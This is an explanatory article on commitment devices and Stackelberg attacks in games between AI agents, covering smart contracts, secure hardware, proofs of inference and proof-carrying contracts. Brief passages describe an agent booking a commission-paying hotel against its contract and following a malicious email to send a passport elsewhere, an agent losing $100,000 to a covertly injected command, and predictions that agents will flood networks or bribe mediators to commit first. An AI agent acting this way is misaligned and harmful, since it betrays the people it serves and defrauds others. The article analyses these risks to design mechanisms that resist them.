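# Stackelberg attacks and commitment devices in games with AI agents, and the design of mechanisms that resist them

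## Why does committing first change a game?

In game theory, a commitment device is anything that binds a player to a strategy in a way that the other players can verify. Examples include a public contract that bars a buyer from paying more than a certain price, and a system that automatically launches a state's missiles if an enemy attacks. Committing leaves a player with fewer choices but often makes it better off, because the other players must plan around what they know it will do.

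AI agents, which are software systems that bargain, trade or otherwise act for somebody, may be able to commit themselves more firmly than people can, for instance by letting others read their code. This matters to anyone who designs mechanisms, which are sets of rules, such as auctions, that turn players' actions into an outcome. Designers usually predict how people will behave under their rules by assuming that nobody can make such a commitment. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls a player's commitment a Stackelberg attack when it moves a game away from the result its designer intended, to that player's advantage or to another's harm.

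### Games and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players make choices and each player's result depends on what the others choose. Players can be people, companies, governments or programs. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, for whatever reason. A strategy is a plan that covers every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play may never reach. Game theorists usually assume that players are rational, which means only that each one picks the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do.

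*Game Theory*, an encyclopedia article (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003), uses the example of an internet provider and a possible customer. The provider chooses high or low quality, the customer chooses whether to buy, and the contract cannot enforce the quality. Each cell gives the provider's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
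| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality is cheaper to provide, so the provider does better with it whatever the customer does (3 rather than 2 if she buys, 1 rather than 0 if she does not). The customer can work this out, so she stays away and both end up with 1. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Here both players would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 2, but the customer has little reason to trust a promise of high quality, because the provider gains by breaking it once she has signed.

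Now suppose the provider has to build the service first, and the customer can look at it before she decides. The table doesn't show the order of moves, so game theorists draw a game tree instead. Each branching point is one player's choice, each branch is a possible move, and each end point gives every player's payoff. They solve the tree by backward induction, which means working out what a rational player would do at the last choices, then going back a step and taking those later choices as given. The customer buys if she sees high quality (2 against 1) and declines if she sees low quality (1 against 0). The provider therefore gets 2 from high quality and 1 from low quality, so it builds the good service. The possible payoffs are the same as before, but each player gets 1 more because the provider commits to its quality before the customer chooses.

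### The coin and the empty threat

Commitment can also be used for extortion. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, player 2 holds a coin and may keep it or hand it to player 1. Player 1 then either does nothing or starts a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without a war, whoever has the coin gets 1 and the other gets 0. War is far worse for both than getting 0.

Without commitment, we can solve the game by backward induction. If player 2 has kept the coin, player 1 can accept 0 or start a war that destroys everything, itself included, so it accepts 0. If player 2 has handed the coin over, player 1 has even less reason for war. Player 2 foresees this and keeps the coin, so the payoffs are (0, 1), with player 1's listed first. A threat by player 1 to start a war unless it gets the coin would be empty, because carrying it out would hurt player 1 much more than accepting 0.

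The definition of Nash equilibrium does not rule out this threat, though. Suppose player 1's plan is "war unless I get the coin" and player 2's plan is to hand it over. Player 2 cannot gain by changing its plan, because that would mean war, and player 1 already has its best possible result. These plans form a Nash equilibrium only because player 2 never tests player 1's bluff. Game theorists therefore often use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player to do the best it can at every point of the tree, including points that play never reaches. The threat fails that standard, and (0, 1) is the only subgame perfect result.

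A commitment device changes the game tree. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a commitment as a cut: before play starts, a player removes some of its own later moves, leaving at least one at each point. In the coin game, player 1 cuts away the option of doing nothing after player 2 has kept the coin. Keeping the coin now leads to war, while handing it over gives player 2 a payoff of 0, so player 2 hands it over. The game ends at (1, 0), and player 1 never has to carry out its threat, however ruinous war would be. In this model, the chance to commit before everyone else cannot leave a player worse off, since the player can always choose a cut that removes nothing.

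To change a game, a commitment must be binding, and the other player must know about it. Landis and Schwartzbach's essay *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* retells a story about two politicians. Boris tells Alice that he will blow up the world unless she gives him her sandwich. She keeps it because she knows he would rather eat a worse lunch than blow up the world. Boris then shows her that he has programmed a computer to carry out the threat and that neither of them can stop it. Alice now gives up the sandwich, unless she had already bound herself with a machine of her own. The threat would fail if she didn't know about his machine, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet doomsday machine deters nobody because the other side has not heard of it.

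Each incoming British prime minister writes secret letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Retaliation would save nobody by then, so it would not be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. A letter written in advance, if the commanders obey it, takes the decision away from anyone who might reconsider. An enemy cannot know whether the letters order retaliation, but Landis and Schwartzbach note that even the possibility should have some deterrent effect.

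The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a bargainer can gain an advantage by visibly giving up the option to back down.

### Leaders, followers and mixed strategies

The formal model is older than Schelling's book. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied a market with two firms in which one, the leader, sets its output first and the other, the follower, responds. Suppose the price is 12 minus the firms' total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it produces 6, the other's best response is 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

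The same construction works for other games. The leader commits to a strategy *s*, and the follower sees it and plays its best response, *f*(*s*). Writing *u* for the leader's payoff, the pair *s\** and *f*(*s\**) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if

*u*(*s\**, *f*(*s\**)) ≥ *u*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) for every strategy *s* open to the leader.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as fixed when checking whether it could do better. A Stackelberg leader instead expects the follower to respond to its strategy, so it can make sense for the leader to commit to a strategy that looks like a bad choice. In the next table, the leader picks the row and its payoff is listed first.

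| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U is better for the leader in both columns. If the two players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, the follower plays Left, and the leader earns 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If the leader instead commits to D before the follower chooses, the follower prefers Right, earning 1 instead of 0, and the leader earns 3. Playing D lowers the leader's payoff by 1 in either column, but it moves the follower to Right, where the leader's payoff is 2 higher in either row. The follower earns 1 with or without the commitment.

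The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, which picks between actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose it commits to U with probability *p* and to D otherwise. The follower then expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so it plays Right as long as *p* is below one half. The leader earns 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*, which rises with *p*. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader earns 3.5 while the follower's payoff falls to 0.5. The leader hardly needs that favourable tie-break, because at *p* = 0.49 the follower strictly prefers Right and the leader still gets 3.49. Just past one half, however, the follower switches to Left and the leader's payoff drops to about 1.5. A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs would therefore do well to keep *p* somewhat below one half.

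*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same game but mistakenly concludes that a leader who cannot randomise captures none of the gain. Committing to D for certain raises the leader's payoff to 3, which achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

The leader's advantage is not specific to these numbers. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that in two-player games, optimal commitment to a mixed strategy never gives the leader a lower payoff than a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. (Strictly, they compare sets of payoffs, because ties can leave more than one equilibrium.) The basic reason is that the leader can always announce its Nash equilibrium strategy. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it, so if ties are broken in the leader's favor, the leader does at least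 as well as before, and it may find a better strategy to announce.

The theorem requires that the leader can randomise and that there are only two players. Without randomising, a leader can lose badly. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player who commits to heads loses every time, whereas one who commits to tossing the coin does as well as in the equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The followers are then also playing against one another, and the leader cannot be sure that they will settle on the responses it hoped for.

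A leader can gain by committing to a mixed strategy without making the follower worse off. Turocy and von Stengel describe a software vendor who can inspect whether a customer is complying with a licence. If the customer complies, she gets 0, and the vendor gets −1 if it inspects and 0 if it doesn't. If she cheats, she gets 10 and the vendor gets −10 without an inspection, while she gets −90 and the vendor gets −6 with one. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the vendor inspects one time in ten and the customer cheats one time in five, so the vendor's expected payoff is −2 and the customer's is 0. If the vendor could publicly commit to inspecting slightly more than one time in ten, the customer would do best never to cheat. She would still get 0, and the vendor's expected loss would fall from 2 to about 0.1.

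### Committing to a rule

In both of these tables, the leader fixes its strategy, mixed or not, before the follower moves, and plays it whatever the follower does. In a reverse Stackelberg game, as Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012) define it in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, the leader instead announces and commits to a function from the follower's possible actions to its own. The follower chooses an action knowing that function, and this choice determines the leader's action. They mention road tolls and electricity prices among the applications. An ordinary Stackelberg commitment is the special case in which the function gives the same leader action for every follower action.

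In the U and D game, the leader could announce: "If you play Left, I will play D. If you play Right, I will play U 99% of the time and D otherwise." The follower now gets 0 from Left and 0.01 on average from Right, so it plays Right. The leader averages 3.99, almost the largest payoff in the table. Punishing Left would also reduce the leader's payoff, from 2 to 1, but as with the nuclear war, the leader never has to carry out the threat.

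A leader can gain considerably more by committing to a rule than to a fixed action. In a numerical example from Groot and colleagues, the leader picks a number *x*, the follower picks a number *y*, and each wants its own cost to be low. The leader's cost is (*y* − 5)² + *x*² and the follower's is *x*² + *y*² − *xy*. The leader's ideal outcome is *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, where its cost is 0. But if it commits to *x* = 0, the follower picks *y* = 0 and the leader's cost is 25. The best fixed number, *x* = 2, only reduces this to 20. If the leader instead announces the rule *x* = 2*y* − 10, the follower's cost is lowest at *y* = 5. The rule then sets *x* to 0, which gives the leader its ideal outcome. The follower's cost is 25, compared with 3 under the best fixed commitment.

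A real follower might refuse to play on such terms. Groot and colleagues point out that economists who study contracts usually allow for this by letting the follower withdraw if the leader's offer leaves it too badly off. The reverse Stackelberg model does not directly include this option, so it probably overstates what a leader can extract from a follower who is free to leave.

The threat in the coin game was also conditional, but player 1 moved second in that game, so any complete strategy already had to specify a response to each of player 2's two possible moves. In the U and D game, the players originally choose at the same time, so a leader who wants to make a conditional commitment needs a device that can observe the follower's move and then act on it, without letting the leader change its mind.

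## What could bind an AI agent, and could such attacks be carried out today?

An AI agent can already bind money it controls by locking it into a blockchain program that nobody can change afterwards. Binding everything an agent does is much harder, and the large attacks in later sections need functions that current blockchains only partly provide.

To support every kind of commitment described so far, a device must let a player make commitments that the player cannot revoke, that the other players can verify before they choose, and that can depend on what those players do.

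| Device | Irrevocable? | Verifiable? | Conditional on others? | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Usually | Yes, the code is public | Yes, on events its blockchain records | The blockchain's operators, and anyone who supplies outside facts |
| Escrowed deposit | Only up to the value of the deposit | Yes | Yes, if the holder can observe the events | The holder of the deposit |
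| Secure hardware | While the machine stays on | Yes, which program runs | Yes | The chip maker, and the host for power and network |
| Proof of model execution | No | Yes, after the event | Not by itself | Only the cryptography and the checking software |
| Proof-carrying contract | Until it ends | Yes | Yes, on what its tools report | The enforcing software, its hardware and the models of its tools |
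| Legal contract | No, but a breach can be costly | By anyone who can read it | Yes | Courts, and the owner's ability to pay |
| Reputation | No | Only past conduct | Loosely | Whoever keeps the record |

### Smart contracts and deposits

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no single party can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored in that record. It can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to its code, and in most cases even its creator cannot alter or delete it (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). Anyone can read the code, and the code can respond to other players' transactions.

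Smart contracts therefore meet all three requirements, but only for events on the blockchain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agreement about the condition of a building, which a smart contract cannot enforce without a reliable source of information about that condition. Everyone who relies on the contract has to trust this source, which programmers call an oracle.

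A deposit can bind a player without taking any option away. In the U and D game from the previous section, the leader wants the follower to expect D, although U gives the leader exactly 1 more in either column. Suppose the leader deposits 1.5 with somebody who will return the money only if the leader plays D. Playing U now earns the leader 0.5 or 2.5, while D earns it 1 or 3, so the follower can expect D. The deposit has to exceed what the player would gain by breaking its word, so deposits are poorly suited to threats that would be ruinous to carry out. In the coin game, player 1 would have to deposit more than it would lose in a nuclear war.

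Both devices bind money or an account, and the person behind the account may have others. A buyer can lock one agent into paying no more than $90 and then send a second agent with $100. Chan and colleagues note that a commitment can also fail if it depends on modifying an agent's weights (the numbers that determine how its model behaves), because the user could shut the agent down. To bind a player in a game, a device has to control every way the player could make the forbidden move.

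### Secure hardware

Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Other players check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected. Engineers call this remote attestation.

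Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, report that running AI models this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips affects performance by no more than about 7%. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware's signature covers the model, its prompt, its inputs and its output together.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from clues such as timing or memory access patterns. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks. The host can also switch off or disconnect the machine, so a commitment to act needs some outside penalty for failing to respond.

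There is a further difficulty when the program is a language model. A matching fingerprint shows which model is running, but it does not tell the other players what the model will do. With a ten-line program, they can work that out by reading it. With billions of weights, they would need a copy to experiment on, and even then they could only sample its behaviour. (A later section deals with agents that read one another's programs.)

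Secure hardware also lets an AI agent commit to forgetting something, which people cannot do. A buyer of information wants to inspect it before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun propose letting the buyer's agent inspect the information inside secure hardware that deletes it if no sale follows, so the seller can show the information without giving it away.

### Proofs that a model ran

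A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The model's owner first publishes a fingerprint that commits the owner to specific weights. When the model produces an output, another program translates the computation into equations and generates a proof that these weights produce this output from this input. Others can check the proof without having the weights.

Until recently, this was too slow for capable models. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that methods at the time could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a 10- to 20-fold overhead in running time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, for each token (a word or part of a word).

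*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reports proving a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, or about 0.023 seconds per token. The proof cost 6.4 cents, but it took about 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve, which works on a 400.7-billion-parameter model and keeps the weights secret, although by default each proof checks only one token of output.

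These systems are not yet convenient for agents that bargain. Repeated Sable proofs would eventually leak the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, far too large for a contract on Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, to check. The proof also covers a whole-number version of the model, which agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in one test. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of inference. The November results weaken that paper's judgement that the overhead is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable, at least for an agent that needs to prove one important decision.

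Faster checks exist for players who will accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a protocol that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds of proving time for an older full-proof system on a 7-billion-parameter model. The protocol then reveals only the values along a path through the network, which leaves most of the computation unchecked.

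Even a perfect proof that took no computation to produce would not be a commitment, because it only shows what the model has already done. The owner can run the model, dislike the answer and do something else. The owner could also rerun the model until it gives a convenient answer, although Sable makes this harder by using a random seed that the owner did not choose. A proof binds a player only when combined with a mechanism that requires a proof before it acts, such as a contract that releases money only for an output with a valid proof.

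Some proposals for cooperation between agents would require proofs about how an agent learns, which take more computation to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) write in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a lightweight kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposed a system that checks an agent's actions before they happen. The agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. For each tool use, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock itself works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and performs the action only if the proof is correct.

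In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a specific AI model and prompt that both sides agree on when they sign. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee. It releases the fee when the agent proves it has booked every night and obtained the visa, and refunds the family if the visa office refuses or 30 days pass.

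The agent in the example tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the agent cannot prove that the hotel has a sufficient rating. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and this also fails because the agent cannot provide the required proof. The Airlock does not need to recognise a conflict of interest or a malicious email to block these actions.

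Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. But the theorem assumes that the parties can trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. The parties also verify the Airlock by remote attestation, which relies on secure hardware and shares its weaknesses.

The system is meant for safe delegation, but it could also support strategic commitment. A contract clause works like the cuts in the earlier game trees. If hotels could verify the contract, they would know that the agent cannot spend more than 2,000 euros, which would strengthen its bargaining position. The family could still send a different agent, unless the Airlock held something the deal required, just as it holds the passport. Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system only for one agent under one contract,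 so it is unclear how well it would handle contracts that refer to one another.

### Courts and reputation

People mostly rely on weaker devices. Schlegel and Sun point out that legal contracts cannot cover every circumstance and are expensive to enforce, while reputation requires accurate monitoring and players patient enough to care about future dealings.

Contracts and reputation have additional problems with AI agents. The law does not generally treat an agent as a legal person that can be liable for breaking a contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues add that legal duties would not by themselves give an agent a reason to care. The agent's owner may still be liable, so a contract can bind the agent indirectly, but only if somebody can find the owner. Blockchain addresses are pseudonymous, which can make the owner hard to find and lets an agent with a bad reputation open a new account.

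Legal contracts are less useful for extortion than smart contracts, because courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to do something illegal, which rules out many threats. A smart contract runs its code whether or not a judge would approve.

### When the operator plays too

The devices discussed so far had neutral operators, but operators can have interests of their own. On a blockchain, a block producer chooses and orders the transactions in the next block, and often sees them before they take effect. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit that can come from ordering, inserting or excluding transactions.

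Suppose an exchange contract holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. It sets prices so that the product of the two holdings stays constant, and it charges no fees. A trader submits an order to buy tokens with $10,000, which would normally get her 90.9 of them. The block producer sees the order and puts its own $10,000 purchase just before it and a sale just after it. The producer's purchase raises the price, so the trader gets only 75.8 tokens, and her purchase raises the price again. The producer then sells its 90.9 tokens for about $11,800, for a profit of about $1,800. The trader could have set a minimum number of tokens she would accept, but the producer would have seen that too and could have pushed the price up to her limit.

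Every program in this example ran exactly as written. The trader's order was a small commitment, and the producer could read it and act before it took effect. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work at the blockchain organisations Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, define MEV broadly as the side effects of letting the mediator of a commitment device play strategically. They compare it to an auctioneer who inserts a fake bid after seeing the real ones. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, real bids of 10 and 6 produce a price of 6, and a fake bid of 9.9 raises it to 9.9.

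The power to exclude transactions matters for conditional commitments. If a contract punishes any player who has not complied by a deadline, a block producer might trigger the punishment by leaving out that player's transaction until the deadline has passed. (A later section describes how producers could use commitments of their own against users.)

The usual remedy is to monitor operators and penalise those who cheat, because this is cheaper than making cheating impossible. Sun and colleagues argue that this fails where rare opportunities are extremely valuable, and mention a loss of $20 million. A penalty, like a deposit, deters only operators who would gain less from cheating than they would lose.

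In some existing experiments, agents learned to propose contracts to one another, and one agent could end up with nearly all the gains from cooperation. Sun and colleagues' main warning is that agents in deployed systems will probably compete to be this agent, which they call the "Stackelberg player". An agent might flood the network so that nobody else's commitment arrives in time, or bribe a mediator to misreport how it works.

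This prediction was based on training environments and the behaviour of trading bots. The reasoning is sound but limited. Committing first is valuable, and agents that maximise profit will look for ways to do it. However, the incidents with crypto-trading agents that Marino and Juels collect are mostly mistakes and thefts, and none is a race to commit first.

### What agents can do in 2026

Agents already have access to the basic tools for binding themselves. Marino and Juels describe AgentKit, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and similar open-source toolkits, which let an agent manage a wallet and deploy smart contracts. A payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency. An agent with these tools can lock up money under a rule it chooses, with no way to take the money back, and show others the rule.

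Some authorities can still intervene. Exchanges can identify customers and refuse to convert their tokens, and stablecoin issuers can freeze the coins they issue. A commitment made in stablecoins therefore depends on the issuer not freezing them.

The agent itself can also be put beyond its owner's control. The agent framework ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis let developers run agents on a decentralised network of computers with secure hardware. Of the products that Marino and Juels describe, this probably comes closest to binding an agent's whole behaviour, though it still relies on that hardware.

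Standards for AI agents are at an early stage. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents, of which 2 had reached final status.

Irrevocable actions are risky for agents that make mistakes. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, lost $100,000 after an attacker covertly gave it a command. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent that misunderstands its user might commit money to a project the user does not support. An owner who expects errors like these has a reason to avoid strong commitments, even when those commitments would help in bargaining.

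### Obstacles on present blockchains

The attacks in *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* require more than locking up money, and Landis and Schwartzbach did not think them feasible when they wrote the essay. One obstacle is that Ethereum users must state their transaction fee in advance, so they cannot offer the block producer a small tip if other users have made certain commitments and a large one otherwise. This obstacle is probably weaker than it sounds, because a contract can pay the block producer directly from its own balance, under any condition it can check. Traders who compete for MEV already make such payments. But these payments fall outside the official fee system, so an attack would need many users to bid through contracts.

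The essay also says that a contract can hardly detect whether another contract exists, let alone what it does. As a workaround, the essay suggests having the contract wait for a while and then check whether a particular address has published a particular program. Since 2019, Ethereum has had an instruction that returns the hash of the code at a given address, so a contract that has the address can easily make this check. But it cannot detect whether the same player controls other addresses.

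Understanding another program seems to be a more basic problem. Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a particular way. So no contract can reliably determine whether a player's program will ever bid more than 5 if the player may submit any program.

An attacker can write the program that it wants the victim to use, publish it, and calculate its hash. The attacker's own contract then needs only a simple rule, such as "If the victim has deployed a program with exactly this hash, bid low. Otherwise, bid high." Comparing the hashes doesn't require understanding either program. The rule rejects a program that behaves identically but differs by one character, but the victim can avoid this by copying the attacker's text. The attacker must also choose a program whose behaviour cannot change later, as it could if the program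 called other programs that somebody can replace.

Proof-carrying contracts suggest another way around the theorem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever bids more than 5, but checking a proof that a particular program never does is routine. An attacker could therefore accept any program submitted with such a proof, and the victim would have to find the proof.

Finally, a threat works only if the target knows about it. Anyone can read code published on a blockchain, but people rarely do. AI agents that read contracts before interacting with them would be easier to threaten. They could protect themselves by refusing to read the contracts, but they would then miss useful offers too.

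Landis and Schwartzbach also argue that the attacks would be so profitable that, if they were possible, somebody would probably have destroyed a blockchain with them already. They recognise that this is weak evidence about the future, because the exchange Uniswap has added a feature that lets users attach their own programs to trades, and they expect such abilities to spread. On balance, a conditional threat between two contracts that know each other's addresses looks feasible today. An attack on the fees of a whole blockchain looks much less feasible, because it depends on how many users bid through contracts that can read one another.

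### If the follower might misread the commitment

Followers may also see a commitment imperfectly. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a tiny chance of error in what followers see can remove the leader's whole advantage.

The U and D game shows why. When the follower could see the leader's move, the leader earned 3 by committing to D, compared with 2 when both moved at once. Suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time, and neither player randomises. If the follower is certain that the leader plays D, it treats any sighting of U as an error and plays Right regardless. The leader can then switch to U and earn 4, so this cannot be an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader plays U, it plays Left whatever it sees, and the leader does best with U and earns 2. This is the only equilibrium without randomising, and in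 it the leader gains nothing by moving first. The same argument holds even if the error rate is one in a billion.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the leader keeps its advantage if players can randomise. The same game has an equilibrium in which the leader plays D 99% of the time. The follower always plays Right when it sees D. When the follower sees U, the leader is equally likely to have played U or to have played D and been misread, so the follower is indifferent and plays Right about 49% of the time. The leader then earns about 2.99 from either move, almost the full value of commitment, and this payoff approaches 3 as the error rate falls towards zero.

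Bagwell's equilibrium exists alongside this one, so the dispute is partly about which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection method that favours the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg result. That equilibrium also seems more plausible when errors are very rare, because Bagwell's requires the follower to ignore evidence that is almost always right.

Bagwell's argument is weaker still for cryptographic devices, because a false proof almost never passes the check (Solberg puts the chance for Sable at about 1 in 2¹⁰³) and a valid one always should. A leader that has committed to D can therefore always show a proof, so a follower that receives none can conclude that the leader has not committed, and play Left. The leader then loses by switching to U, so committing to D can be part of an equilibrium even if nobody randomises. Bagwell's problem returns only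 if a follower sometimes fails to recognise a genuine commitment, because a message gets lost or the follower misunderstands the code. Such misunderstanding is much more likely when the commitment consists of a language model and a prompt than when it is a few lines of a smart contract.

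## What is a Stackelberg attack when every player can commit?

When only one player can commit, the others respond to its commitment, but when several can, one player's commitment can depend on another's, which makes new kinds of threat possible.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the British letters of last resort. Suppose spies tell a new prime minister that the enemy will learn what the letters say, and that enemy submarines have orders to attack if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would now start a war, while forbidding it would leave Britain without a deterrent. The letters helped Britain as long as only Britain could commit, but here the enemy has first committed to a response that depends on what the letters say.

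### Commitments as moves in a larger game

The first section described a commitment as a cut, which removes some of a player's later moves. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach add a condition for games with hidden moves. A player must remove the same moves at every point in an information set, which is a group of points the player can't tell apart when it reaches them. This stops a player from using a commitment to react to something it can't observe.

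A player could write infinitely many programs to act on its behalf, but the other players care only about which moves a program leaves possible. Two programs that leave the same moves possible therefore count as the same cut, and a finite game has only finitely many cuts.

A shop first decides whether to order goods from a supplier. If it orders, the supplier charges a low or a high price. If it doesn't order, the supplier either scraps the goods or gives them away, in which case the shop can get them for free.

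| Shop | Supplier | Shop's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Low price | 5 | 2 |
| Orders | High price | 3 | 4 |
| Walks away | Scraps the goods | 0 | 1 |
| Walks away | Gives them away | 2 | 0 |

Without commitments, the supplier charges the high price if the shop orders and scraps the goods if it doesn't. The shop expects this, so it orders and gets 3 instead of 0. The supplier gets 4.

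To let the shop commit, the model adds a new point at the top of the tree, where the shop chooses a cut. Each branch leads to a copy of the original game without the removed moves. The shop has one point with two moves, so it has three possible cuts: remove nothing, remove ordering or remove walking away. Backward induction gives (3, 4), (0, 1) and (3, 4) in the three copies, so the shop gains nothing by committing. The supplier has two points with two moves each, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 cuts, but none of them can improve on the 4 it already gets.

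Now suppose both can commit, and the shop commits first. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach expand such a game from the bottom up, starting with the last commitment, which is the supplier's. The supplier's nine cuts produce nine copies of the game, each with its own decision point for the shop. They then add the shop's commitment above these copies. The shop has three options at each of its nine points, so it has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible cuts. Each one amounts to a rule specifying what the shop will do after every commitment the supplier might make.

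The shop's best rule is to order if the supplier commits to the low price and to walk away otherwise. In terms of cuts, the shop removes walking away in the three copies where the supplier has ruled out the high price, and removes ordering in the other six. The supplier gets 2 if it complies and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it commits to the low price and the payoffs become (5, 2).

The supplier loses 2 here because it can commit. If it had no commitment device, the shop would know that it could not rely on any promise of a low price, and would have to order at the high price or get nothing. Declining to use the device does not help, because the shop's rule treats this as a refusal. The supplier would be better off if it could prove that it had no device. In this model, being able to commit second can hurt a player, although being able to commit first never does.

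If the supplier commits first instead, it can bind itself to the high price, and the payoffs stay at (3, 4).

### One commitment, two commitments and more

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that a game with one commitment move has the same result as a Stackelberg game in which the committing player is the leader. Any strategy the leader could announce corresponds to a cut of the game tree that leaves the leader one move at each of its turns, and backward induction on the remaining tree finds the follower's best response. Conversely, if the leader picks a cut that leaves some moves open, it could have fixed in advance the moves it was going to make, with the same result.

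They also prove that in a two-player game, two commitment moves give the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, with the first player to commit as the leader. The shop's rule works like the ones in the first section, except that it responds to the supplier's commitment rather than to an action the supplier has already taken. This lets the shop threaten the supplier even though the shop moves first in the original game.

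The same construction works for any number of commitments. With three, the first player can respond to the second player's rule for responding to the third. The construction can also describe several leaders who cannot read one another's commitments, if each must make the same cut whatever the others do.

### Resilience

*Stackelberg Attacks* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses this model to define when commitments leave a game unaffected. Let *G* be a game with *n* players, and let *P* be a list of different players in the order they commit. Then *C*ₚ(*G*) is the game *G* with those commitment moves added at the top.

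Two games are equivalent if, for every subgame perfect equilibrium of either one, the other has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives every player the same payoff. A game *G* is Stackelberg *k*-resilient if *C*ₚ(*G*) is equivalent to *G* for every list *P* of *k* different players. It is fully Stackelberg resilient if it is *n*-resilient, meaning all the players can commit, in any order, without changing the equilibrium payoffs.

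The shop's game is 1-resilient, because neither player can change the result by committing alone. It is not 2-resilient, because the result changes when the shop commits before the supplier. The result stays the same in the other order, but 2-resilience requires that it stay the same in every order. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, justify this requirement by assuming that the blockchain orders commitments randomly, so a designer cannot rely on getting a safe order. The players on the list must be different because a player who commits twice in a row gains nothing from the second commitment.

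*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) uses a slightly weaker definition. It requires every equilibrium with commitments to match an equilibrium without them, but not the reverse, so commitments may eliminate some of the original equilibria. If the original game has only one set of equilibrium payoffs, as in the shop's game, the two definitions agree.

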